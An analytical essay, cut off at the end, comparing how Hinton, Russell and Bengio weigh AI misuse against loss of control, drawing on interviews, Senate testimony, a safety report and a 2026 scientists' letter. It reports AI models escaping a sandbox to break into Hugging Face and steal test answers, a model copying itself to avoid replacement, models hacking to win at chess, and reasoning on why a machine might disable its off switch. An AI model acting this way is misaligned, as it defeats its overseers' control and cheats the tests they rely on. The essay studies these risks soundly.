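Hinton separated the two fears much more clearly in December 2024, when he went to Stockholm to collect his Nobel Prize. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded on 6 December, he said the short-term risks were "very important and very urgent" and came mainly from people misusing AI. The longer-term risk, he said, was that AI would become more intelligent than people and take over.

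Hinton said the short-term risks included fake videos, which were already corrupting elections, and phishing, which language models had probably made much more effective. He said AI would soon make it fairly easy to design something like Covid, so that "one crazy person" could cause endless chaos. He thought companies were crazy to release the weights of large models, which anyone could then retrain for such purposes. He was less worried about biased models, because researchers can freeze a model and measure its bias, whereas people change their behaviour when they know someone is measuring it.

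He was less definite about takeover. He thought anyone who was sure that it would all be fine, or that takeover was inevitable, was crazy. He was concerned mainly because less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good example he knew of was a baby controlling its mother, and that took a lot of evolution to develop.

He made the same division in his speech at the Nobel banquet on 10 December. This time the short-term risks included surveillance by authoritarian governments, terrible new viruses and weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. He said all of them required "urgent and forceful attention". He then turned to a "longer term existential threat" from digital beings more intelligent than people, and said the world "urgently" needed research on how to stop them from wanting control. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term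 profits”* has the full text of the speech.

Hinton therefore used urgent language about both misuse and takeover. Work to prevent a harm that is years away can already be urgent if that work will take years. When he called misuse the urgent danger, he meant that the harm was close or had already begun, not that takeover could wait.

### Sorting the Nobel interview three ways

The Nobel interview gives different results depending on how a reader sorts it.

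Hinton named five short-term dangers: lost jobs and inequality, fake videos, cyberattacks, engineered viruses and biased models. Lost jobs and biased models are usually by-products rather than deliberate harm, but the other three are misuse. He named one danger from AI systems themselves, so misuse is the larger group by number, whether or not the by-products are counted as misuse.

Sorting by urgency gives the same result, since he called the short-term risks "very urgent" and put takeover later.

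Takeover comes before misuse when Hinton's concerns are sorted by severity instead of urgency. He said he wished he had worried sooner about "this existential threat", meaning superintelligence. He didn't call any form of misuse existential. The worst he said of an engineered virus was that the chaos would be endless.

| Method | What Hinton said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dangers | Three kinds of deliberate harm, two by-products and one takeover | Misuse first |
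| Urgency | The short-term risks are "very urgent" | Misuse first |
| Severity | Only superintelligence is an "existential threat" | Misalignment first |

A person's main fear is the most severe threat that they consider a real possibility. The Nobel interview gives somewhat limited evidence that Hinton considers takeover a real possibility. Its only probability is a 50 percent chance that AI would become smarter than people within roughly four to nineteen years, which isn't an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Six months later, Hinton gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. With eight billion people alive, a 10 percent chance means 800 million expected deaths, the same as an engineered virus with an even chance of killing 1.6 billion people. Hinton didn't make this calculation himself, but on his figure takeover probably ranks first by expected harm as well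 as by severity.

### Why he talks mostly about takeover

In June 2025, on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Hinton again divided the risks into misuse by people and takeover by AI. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he said that misuse accounted for "most of the risks and all of the short term risks". He said he talked mainly about takeover because so many people doubted that the risk was real.

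How often Hinton mentions takeover is therefore a poor guide to how bad he thinks it is. If everyone already believed that AI might take over but doubted that terrorists could use it, he might talk mostly about terrorists without changing his mind about which was worse.

His own precautions are also a poor guide to which risk worries him more, because a household can protect its savings against hackers but can do little about a superintelligence. He told Bartlett that he had spread his family's money across three Canadian banks in case a cyberattack brought one down, and that this was one of the few ways he had radically changed what he did.

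Hinton also gave his most alarming description of misuse on the podcast. He said that someone with a grudge, a little knowledge of molecular biology and a lot of knowledge of AI might want to "destroy the world" with a new virus, and that a small cult could design several for a few million dollars. Governments would at least fear retaliation or the virus spreading to their own people. Hinton didn't say whether such an attacker could succeed in killing everyone. If he thinks so, misuse could be as severe as takeover, and this is the best evidence for putting him under "both".

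In an interview published that December, Hinton told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 but had timed his 2023 departure so that he could speak freely to the New York Times. He had wanted to warn about "super-intelligent AI taking control" (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). He considered the risks from people misusing AI "more urgent", but takeover was the risk that people didn't seem to understand.

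Hinton was recalling events from more than two years earlier, and people's memories of their motives tend to drift towards what they believe now. But his later account fits his remarks to MIT Technology Review and the explanation broadcast by WNYC, both from around the time he left. His remark about "bad actors" was sincere, but they weren't his main reason for speaking out.

### How an ordinary goal could lead to takeover

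On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke at a closed briefing for US senators of both parties, which Senator Bernie Sanders had convened to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The other speakers were Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the breach at Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

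He explained his reasoning in an interview with *The Atlantic* eight days later. To reach a goal, an AI agent has to break it into smaller ones, or subgoals. An agent organising a conference, for example, needs to book a hall, even if nobody mentioned one. Most subgoals are as harmless as this, but two help with almost any goal. One is survival, because an agent can't finish its task after someone has switched it off. The other is control, because an agent with more control can get more done. People who might switch the agent off or deny it control are then obstacles to its goal.

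Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. Hinton thought a moderately intelligent agent would decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

The moderately intelligent agent behaves like one of Schneier's genies, and Hinton agrees with Schneier that better understanding would help with this kind of mistake. But he thinks a second problem would remain, because an AI that understands what people want may not care about it. He said present systems mainly aim "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not to promote human well-being. He thought even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside when its task required it. An AI much smarter than people, he said, would often take control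 simply "because that's the way to get stuff done".

Putin came up in this interview too, as someone who might give an AI nefarious goals. But Hinton added that an AI might derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people "even if it's not a bad actor" who gives it the goal. In his 2023 example a malicious person had to start the process, but in the 2026 version an ordinary user's reasonable request was enough, which makes it clearly a case of misalignment.

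Some researchers reply that people build these systems and can build them to obey. Hinton attributes this view to Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who once worked with him. Hinton answered in the Nobel interview that engineers write only the program that determines how a neural network learns. The network then gets its structure from data, he said, and nobody knows exactly how it will behave. He compared training to raising a child through rewards, punishments and, above all, good examples. He complained that companies train chatbots on everything they can get, including the diaries of serial killers.

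He returned to the problem in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a public event in Toronto. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes his objection that getting a model to give answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". The raters may also be much less intelligent than the system, and he compared them to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

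Hinton's argument explains why an AI might try to gain control. It doesn't establish that an AI could succeed against people determined to stop it, and it depends on the system pursuing its goal without treating the limits people set as part of the task. Hinton cited the agents that broke into Hugging Face that July, which are evidence that some systems do ignore such limits, but much weaker evidence that a system could keep control once people noticed.

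Some of the remedies he suggests address this danger, and others address both. In the same week as the Senate briefing, he told CNN that a "kill switch" wouldn't work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). This is consistent with what he said in 2023 about manipulation, since an AI good enough at persuasion could talk people out of using the switch. He also wants companies to prove to independent evaluators that a model is safe before they release it, much as drug companies must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration. Like the tests Gates proposed, this requirement would guard against both dangers.

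His most unusual proposal addresses misalignment. He told Zhao that developers should try to give a superintelligence something like maternal instincts, so that it cares more about people than about itself. Most mothers wouldn't switch off their instincts even if they could, because they know their children would suffer, and Hinton thinks an AI able to rewrite its own code might keep its concern for people for the same reason. If one AI turned against people, other AIs would have to restrain it. Nobody yet knows how to build such instincts. The proposal would do little about terrorists who train their own model, except perhaps by giving people a more powerful protector.

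### What the 10 to 20 percent refers to

The best-known part of Hinton's position is his estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity. On Bartlett's podcast, he gave this figure for takeover alone, not misuse. He set no time limit and called the figure "just gut". He chose a number between the estimates of people who put the risk below 1 percent and those of people like Yudkowsky, who are sure of disaster. He also based it on a hope that enough research would produce AI that never wants to harm anyone.

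Journalists have since given different periods for the figure. The News International refers to AI "eventually" wiping out humanity, while Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, gives the period as the coming decades. The period affects how alarming the number is, because a 10 percent chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year, but over thirty years it is about a third of 1 percent a year. Without a time limit, readers cannot calculate a yearly risk.

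People also compare estimates of different outcomes. At a panel described in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, Tegmark said his estimate was higher than Hinton's, but he was talking about the collapse of civilisation, which misuse could also cause and some people could survive. Aaronson's 2 percent estimate also included misuse, yet Hinton's estimate for takeover alone is at least five times as high.

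Jensen Huang, who led the chip company Nvidia, attacked the estimate on a New York Times podcast in September 2026, saying it was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview published on 13 October, the same day he signed a letter with hundreds of other scientists about AI models that can hack. He said he was pointing out a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

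Huang is right that the number is a guess, and Hinton had already said that experts are guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). Nobody can measure how often superintelligence leads to disaster, because nobody has built it. A figure close to zero is just as hard to justify scientifically for the same reason.

Huang's other complaint was too sweeping. Hinton admits to at least one large mistake, which was thinking for most of his career that superintelligence was a long way off, but that is the opposite of alarmism. He also told the *Guardian* that a few years ago people had dismissed the idea of rogue agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction. "And it's all happened," he said.

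The bus comparison works better as an argument about how sure people need to be before they act, since it doesn't support the number itself. Most passengers would also refuse a bus with a 1 percent chance of crashing, so Hinton's estimate could be ten times too high and he would still have a point. The comparison is less helpful for judging what people lose by refusing, because a passenger can wait for the next bus, while a world that gave up AI would lose the medical advances Hinton expects from it. He told *The Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, although Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, describes him as firmly in favour of slowing down.

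### Misalignment first, and no longer so far off

Hinton's interviews as a whole put him under "misalignment first". He has consistently used "existential threat" for AI that takes over, and he told Zhao that his mission was to warn about risks, in particular that AI "won't need us anymore". In his latest interview, from November 2026, Kennedy asked whether AI might exterminate mankind. Hinton said there was "a significant chance of that", and that an AI could easily get rid of people if it saw them as an obstacle to what it wanted.

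Hinton has said that anyone who thinks takeover is inevitable is crazy, and his estimate leaves an 80 to 90 percent chance that AI won't wipe people out. Some summaries make him sound more fatalistic. GZERO Media's *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton*, for example, describes him as warning that AI will "eventually destroy humanity itself".

A reader could choose "both" for Hinton by taking his remarks about a cult with a virus as a claim about extinction. The case for that choice is weak, because he has had many chances to call engineered viruses an existential threat and has reserved that term for superintelligence.

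His label also needs a note that he considered misuse more urgent, at least until December 2025. The gap in urgency has narrowed since then. In the Nobel interview he thought AI smarter than people might be as much as nineteen years away, or even further. In October 2026 he told the *Guardian* that people had "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports a similar warning from another interview that month, that there might be only one or two years left to prepare. He still takes misuse seriously, but he no longer describes takeover as a problem for later.

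## Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio in testimony and since

Hinton has mostly explained his views in interviews, where journalists chose the questions. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the Statement on AI Risk, left a more orderly record. On 25 July 2023, eight weeks after the Statement came out, they testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee and submitted long written statements. Russell mainly feared machines with the wrong objectives. Bengio shared that fear but also warned that someone might set a machine loose on purpose.

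Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on AI for more than 40 years and co-wrote its best-known textbook. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton.

The third witness, Dario Amodei, runs Anthropic, an AI company whose first investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Both are major funders of work on AI risk, so Amodei doesn't count as a scientist outside effective altruism. He is still a useful comparison because he had signed the same sentence as Russell and Bengio but weighed the dangers very differently.

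### What the three written statements covered

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), Amodei sorted AI risks by when he expected them. The short-term risks included bias and misinformation. The medium-term risks, two to three years away, were mainly misuse, especially in biology. In the long term, he wrote, AI systems that act on their own might threaten humanity as a whole.

He spent most of his statement on the medium term. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI models could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed for a biological attack, though unreliably. He expected later models to supply all of it unless companies took precautions. He called the long-term risks "at least potentially real" but hard to make policy about because they were abstract and distant, and suggested using the nearer risks as practice for them.

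Russell's priorities were almost the reverse. In his statement, published by his research centre as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he gave biological and chemical weapons a couple of hundred words out of several thousand. He cited an MIT exercise in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens to students, and he wanted any system that gives such help taken off the market. He discussed disinformation at more length, but as a risk of existing systems. He wrote that human extinction was a risk because nobody knows how to control AGI.

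In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio described the three scenarios that concerned him most, without ranking them: someone uses AI as a weapon, an AI tool causes harm by accident, or people lose control of an AI that tries to preserve itself.

He came closer to a ranking in his opening remarks. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he listed discrimination as an immediate risk and disinformation as a growing one, then mentioned "even more concerning ones in the future like loss of control of superhuman AIs". This places loss of control above disinformation, but he left biological weapons off the list, so it doesn't show how he ranked them.

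| Witness | Misuse | Loss of control | Main requests to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | His main subject, especially biology | Possible but distant | Secure the supply of chips and models, test new models, fund research on testing |
| Russell | Short passages on weapons, disinformation and bad actors | His main subject | Create an agency, recall systems that behave unacceptably, require a way to shut systems down |
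| Bengio | One of three scenarios | One of three scenarios, which a person could cause deliberately | Regulate and license powerful AI, spend far more on safety research, develop defences against rogue AI |

Russell thought AI companies should have to show their products are safe, as aircraft and drug makers do. But he admitted nobody could write a test to pick out only the systems that might end humanity. So he proposed banning behaviour that is easier to recognise, such as an AI copying itself, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build weapons. The government would recall a system that did any of these things until its maker could show it wouldn't happen again. He expected companies to study their systems much harder if a recall could put them out of business.

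A recall would come too late for a system that had already copied itself onto other people's computers. Russell therefore also wanted companies to build in a mechanism for shutting down a system and all its copies, though this would help only if the system couldn't disable the mechanism.

Bengio said governments could limit who has access to powerful AI, how far its goals depart from what people intend, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. An AI that controls weapons, for example, can do more damage than one that controls a building's heating. When Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness for one or two priorities, Bengio called for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Russell chose the agency and the recalls, and Amodei chose testing.

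These requests are a poor guide to what each witness feared most. Amodei wanted testers to give priority to misuse, but he also wanted them to check whether systems could escape control. Russell's list of banned behaviour also covers both dangers. The questions at the hearing are an even worse guide, because the senators asked about elections first and so all three witnesses talked about disinformation.

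### Why a machine might resist correction

Russell's fear starts from what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine makes the outcome worse. Russell calls this the King Midas problem. As an example, he argued that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks learned to make people's views more extreme, because people with extreme views are more predictable. He acknowledged that platforms had kept researchers from testing this on a large scale.

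People can usually correct a simple algorithm if its owner agrees, but a more capable machine might try to stop them. Suppose a machine assigns, with no uncertainty, 10 points to its plan and zero to being switched off, and estimates a 30 percent chance that people will try to switch it off. With these invented numbers, its expected score is 7 if it lets them and 10 if it disables the switch.

The machine can prefer 10 to 7 without fearing death or disliking people. People's objections don't change its choice, because it is certain of its objective and they give it no information about what that objective should be. If the objective is wrong, the machine has a reason to stop people from fixing it when they discover the mistake.

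Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose it assigns a 70 percent chance to its plan being worth 10 points to people, and a 30 percent chance to its being worth minus 20. Going ahead is worth 1 point on average. Letting people decide is worth 7, provided they stop the plan if it would hurt them and allow it otherwise. The machine then has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because someone reaching for the switch is evidence that the plan would do harm.

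Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley analysed a problem of this kind in 2017 and called it the off-switch game. In his testimony he listed "assistance games", the wider family it belongs to, among the promising approaches to safe AI, but said the technology was far from ready. The reasoning also has limits. If people mistakenly stopped more than six out of seven good plans, the machine in the example would do better to ignore them. It would also have less reason to defer to people as it became more certain, rightly or wrongly, about what they want.

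Language models fit the argument less well, because nobody writes down an objective for them in the same way. Russell told the Senate that they learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human goals in the process. He mentioned an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages trying to persuade a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. He thought picking up goals this way made the problem worse, since people can't correct objectives they don't know about.

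He was right that hidden goals are harder to correct, but they don't necessarily make a system resist correction. A system has little reason to protect its future for the sake of a goal that appears in one conversation and not in the next. The argument applies better to AI agents trained with rewards to finish long tasks. Such agents barely worked in 2023 and are common now.

### Russell's funding and when his concern began

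Russell is a borderline case for a list of scientists outside effective altruism because of the funding for his research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Coefficient Giving provided about $5.6 million to launch it in 2016 and about $11 million more in 2021, enough that a strict reader could leave him out.

But Russell was worried before the first grant. He and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, by asking what would happen if AI research succeeded, more than fifteen years before effective altruism had a name. In 2023 Russell told the Senate that he had worked on control for "the last decade", which means he started about three years before the grant. He traced the problem to a 1951 lecture in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing said people should expect machines to take control. He also cited Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so he had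 some contact with the movement's ideas.

The centre would probably be smaller without these donors, but Russell has been a professor at Berkeley since the 1980s and would still have his job. He also told the Senate that foundations and private individuals paid for most AI safety research at the time, including part of a government programme at the National Science Foundation. Leaving out everyone who took such money would exclude many of the people who had studied the problem longest, so it seems best to include Russell and disclose the funding.

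His main fear is much easier to classify. "Misalignment first" fits both his testimony and what he told Gizmodo about the pause letter.

### From misuse to loss of control

Near the end of his written statement, Russell acknowledged that none of his research proposals would stop "bad actors" from deliberately running a capable but unsafe AI for their own ends. They could then lose control of it, and the result could be a loss of human control across the world.

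Bengio wrote that people could lose control of an AI if someone gave it a goal that "includes or implies maintenance of its own agency", which amounts to a goal of survival. He said this could happen by accident but could also be "intentional by the human creator". In an essay based on the testimony, he again distinguished intentional from unintended loss of control.

The first step in his argument is that an AI's goals are separate from its abilities. He compared this to a contract, where what a company promises is separate from how well it can deliver. Someone who gets hold of a capable AI can keep its abilities and replace its goal, sometimes just by changing the instructions.

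Bengio told the senators that training a large model might cost $100 million, but that anyone could cheaply adapt a model once a company had released its weights. People had also found it easy to turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet without anyone approving each step.

The person then gives the agent the goal of surviving, or a harmful goal that it can achieve only if it survives. Bengio asked the senators to imagine that the agent had superhuman hacking skills, internet access and a bank account. He asked whether it would be impossible for such a system to copy itself to other computers, earn money through fraud or trading, and pay people to work for it. If it did, even the person who started it might be unable to stop it.

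That series of questions is the weakest part of the argument. Bengio argued that nobody can guarantee these things are impossible, which is a good reason for caution. But this doesn't show that they are likely, and he was assuming a superhuman AI that didn't exist in 2023.

Very few people would want to release an AI like this, but one might be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every group able to run such a system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of deliberately releasing it. The chance that at least one group does so in a given year is about 1 percent with ten groups and about 63 percent with 1,000.

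This explains why Bengio cared so much about access. He had supported open-source software throughout his career, but he asked the senators to prevent further releases of large models. He quoted Hinton, who had asked whether people would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Bengio estimated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but said it couldn't eliminate the risk because bad actors ignore rules. So he also wanted secure laboratories to develop defences with help from AI.

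Bengio saw that restricting access creates another danger, because it leaves a few companies or governments in charge of very powerful systems. He wanted many of the licensed organisations to have a duty to spread the benefits. He also wanted several countries to run the defensive laboratories together, so that if one stopped being a democracy, the others could still resist it. He hoped shared oversight would keep the laboratories from starting an arms race of their own.

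The same outcome can count as misuse or misalignment, depending on what the person wanted. If someone tells an AI to survive at any cost and it does, it has followed its instructions, so this is misuse that ends in loss of control. If someone wants help with one cyberattack and the AI works out for itself that it must avoid being shut down, this is misalignment triggered by a malicious person. Victims might not be able to tell the two cases apart, but an AI that perfectly followed its user's wishes would prevent only the second.

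### How the International AI Safety Report divides the risks

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments set up after the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The second edition, published in February 2026, had more than 100 expert advisers and contributors, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

In this edition Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into three groups:

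- **Malicious use** covers criminal content such as scams, attempts to influence people, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** cover effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

Malicious use takes up about 26 pages of the report and loss of control about eight. These page counts don't rank the risks, because the report summarises existing research and there is much more evidence about misuse. Criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail, while no AI has permanently escaped human control.

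Bengio's own scenario doesn't fit the division very well. If someone deliberately releases an AI with a survival goal, the AI hasn't malfunctioned, but people still lose control of it. In his testimony, Bengio classed this case as loss of control, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues classed it as malicious use.

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. According to the first edition, from January 2025, some considered it implausible in the next several years, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The second edition doesn't settle the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks already causing documented harm from others that are more uncertain but could be severe. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early could lock in measures that don't work, but waiting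 for proof could leave people unprotected.

The report also says that AI models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, which makes the disagreement harder to resolve. It came out about five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so it could not cover that incident.

The report is a joint document, so it can't show how Bengio himself ranks the risks. It has no chapter on concentrated power, for example, although he had raised that danger with the Senate.

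### What Bengio has said since 2023

Bengio began to warn publicly about AI in March 2023, a few weeks before Hinton left Google. In TIME's 2023 profile *Yoshua Bengio*, he says the two reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". He had already spoken out about discrimination, AI weapons and the concentration of power, but ChatGPT convinced him that AI as capable as people might be only years away.

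He therefore counts as outside effective altruism, though he has ties to people and donors connected with it. He thanked Hendrycks, among others, for comments on his Senate testimony, and Coefficient Giving was one of the first donors to LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany have since given LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, so it no longer depends mainly on such donors.

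In 2023 Bengio considered misuse the more urgent danger. That August he told a US government advisory group that misuse could directly threaten democracy and national security within one to three years (Bengio 2023, *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*). He listed loss of control last, but his list, much like Amodei's, was ordered by time rather than by severity.

Over the next two years Bengio talked more about loss of control. In September 2024 he was one of about a dozen leading scientists who worried that AI might soon be beyond human control, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI could soon be beyond our control* (2024). He also still feared concentrated power. The OECD's *Yoshua Bengio Warns of Uncontrollable AI Dangers* (2024) lists it alongside uncontrollable AI among his warnings that November, though this summary is AI-generated and is weak evidence for his exact emphasis.

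In a May essay for TIME (2025), Bengio compared AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in fog, with no guardrails. By 2025 he could also point to experiments. In *How to Make AI Safe*, Bengio (2025) said he was "genuinely unsettled" by two results. In one, an AI model learned that a new version would replace it and copied its own code onto the computer where the new version was going to run. In the other, models that were losing at chess hacked the computer to win. He acknowledged that these were controlled experiments without serious consequences.

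These examples differ from the deliberate release he described in 2023 because nobody had asked the models to copy themselves or cheat. He also discussed the replacement experiment in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, and pointed out that the situation was not unusual, since developers eventually replace every AI system.

His proposed solution, "Scientist AI", is the main project at LawZero. It would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Before an AI agent acted, Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high. This could protect against a user with bad intentions as well as a misaligned agent. But someone who ran their own copy of an agent could leave out the safeguard, so it wouldn't stop the deliberate release that Bengio described to the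 Senate. The limits on access he called for would still matter for preventing that.

In October 2025, Bengio told an interviewer that companies racing for dominance could bring humanity closer to extinction by creating machines with their own "preservation goals" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). This is his clearest link between extinction and an AI's own goals. When the Superintelligence Statement came out that month, he still mentioned malicious use alongside misalignment.

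The AI break-ins of 2026 made Bengio's warnings more immediate. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, an essay for TIME on 9 September, Bengio (2026) called recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". A week later he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and needed safeguards like those for nuclear weapons, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). In The Korea Times's summary of the interview, he named autonomous agents as the central threat because they can break into computers and manipulate people. He also wanted treaties and democratic institutions to govern AI, which fits his earlier worry about who would control it.

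On 24 November Bengio gave an interview to CBS. CBS News ran it under the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). The quotation is alarming but doesn't identify one danger as the worst.

The label "both" fits Bengio best in July 2023. He considered loss of control more worrying than disinformation, but said that people could cause it deliberately or by accident and didn't say which was worse. By the end of 2026, "misalignment first" fits better, because he has linked extinction to machines with goals of their own and treats autonomous agents as the main threat. He already feared loss of control in 2023, so the change is mostly in what he expects to cause it.

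The label needs a note that he considered misuse more urgent in 2023 and also fears concentrated power. A reader could reasonably keep him under "both", since an autonomous agent can be dangerous because of what its owner wants, and he has never withdrawn his warning that someone might release one on purpose.

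## The October 2026 scientists' letter on AI systems that hack

On 13 October 2026, Bengio, Russell, Hinton and several hundred other scientists, many of them from computer security, signed another open letter, this one about AI systems that break into other people's computers. Cyberattacks are the standard example of misuse, but nobody had told the systems that prompted this letter to attack anyone outside their tests. People who worry about criminals and people who worry about misaligned AI could both find their concern in the letter.

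### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* says the models had no guardrails during the tests and ran in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have kept them off the internet. In one test, instead of solving the problem, they got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to steal the answers.

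Hugging Face announced the attack in mid-July, but OpenAI didn't say until days later that its own models were responsible. Until then, the public couldn't tell whether a person was behind the attack. Its speed suggested that a machine had carried it out. Hugging Face said no human could have managed the barrage of more than 17,000 separate actions, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026).

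The breach prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It found that several Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, the first as early as April. The damage from all these incidents appears to have been limited.

### What the letter asks for

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) says the incidents could be seen as evidence that AI alignment matters, or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger sandboxes would have prevented. The letter doesn't choose between these interpretations and says that both better alignment and stronger sandboxes are necessary. It adds that without immediate changes, future incidents "will be far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure".

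It makes three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of hacking should immediately adopt strong containment. At first they should keep such models airgapped by default, meaning disconnected from the internet.
- An international body should set standards for alignment, and for kinds of containment that allow a model more access than an airgap does. It should also keep a record of containment failures.
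- Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

The reported number of signatories depends on when the journalist counted. News.at's *Forscher fordern strengere Regulierung von KI-Modellen* (2026) reported about 300 experts from 27 countries. On the same day, Reuters's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported about 400 from 34 countries. The letter's page lists 420.

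Some coverage made the proposed body sound more powerful than it would be. The Reuters headline describes it as enforcing standards, and Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, calls it a regulator. The letter calls for a body that would write standards and keep a register, but doesn't mention licences, inspections or fines. Reporting would be compulsory, but the letter doesn't say who would compel it.

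News.at and Reuters also reported that the scientists considered voluntary commitments insufficient. Six large technology companies had made such commitments at the White House a month earlier. This argument isn't in the published letter, though the organisers may have made it to journalists.

### An attack without a human attacker

The breach counts as misalignment rather than misuse because OpenAI's testers wanted the models to hack only inside the test, not to break into another company.

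The letter mostly describes the danger in the same way. It describes the models as getting past the sandboxes, and gives "misaligned goals" as its example of why a model might cause a security failure. It doesn't mention criminals or hostile governments. It also doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, and the worst harm it names is damage to critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies.

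Someone who mainly fears malicious people could sign the letter without reservation, because a model that can break into Hugging Face for its own convenience could do the same for a criminal. The letter calls for containing "cyber-capable" models, a term that describes an ability without specifying who directs it. But the letter's requests don't protect equally well against misuse and misalignment.

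| Request | Against malicious users | Against misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Airgap models that can hack | Keeps outsiders from reaching the model online, but not from running their own copy | Keeps the model away from outside targets |
| Limit what internet-connected models can do | Blocks a forbidden action even if a user asked for it | Blocks a forbidden action even if nobody asked for it |
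| Improve alignment | Helps only if the model also learns to refuse harmful requests | Addresses the cause |
| Report and publish containment failures | Covers an attack only if containment failed | Shows how often models get out, and how |

Limits on what a connected model can do protect against misuse and misalignment about equally, because they apply whatever the reason for an action. The airgap also keeps criminals out, but only by cutting off every online customer. A company worried only about criminals would more likely vet its customers and watch for suspicious requests.

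The letter asks for neither of these, and it doesn't ask companies to protect their models' weights from theft. The register would also miss most misuse. If a criminal gets a public chatbot to write software for blackmail, no containment system has failed, so the company would have nothing to report.

The letter describes alignment as a way to make models behave predictably. That would have helped in July, but hackers also want models that predictably follow instructions. Together, the requests would do more to address fears of misalignment than fears of misuse, even though the letter is about a kind of harm people usually associate with misuse.

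Journalists summarised the letter very differently. Landymore's (2026) headline, *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, presented it as a warning about runaway models. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* reported the letter's charge of irresponsible security practice but left out the preceding sentence, which is about alignment. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete, and a reader of only one would misjudge what the scientists had agreed to.

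### Signatories from computer security

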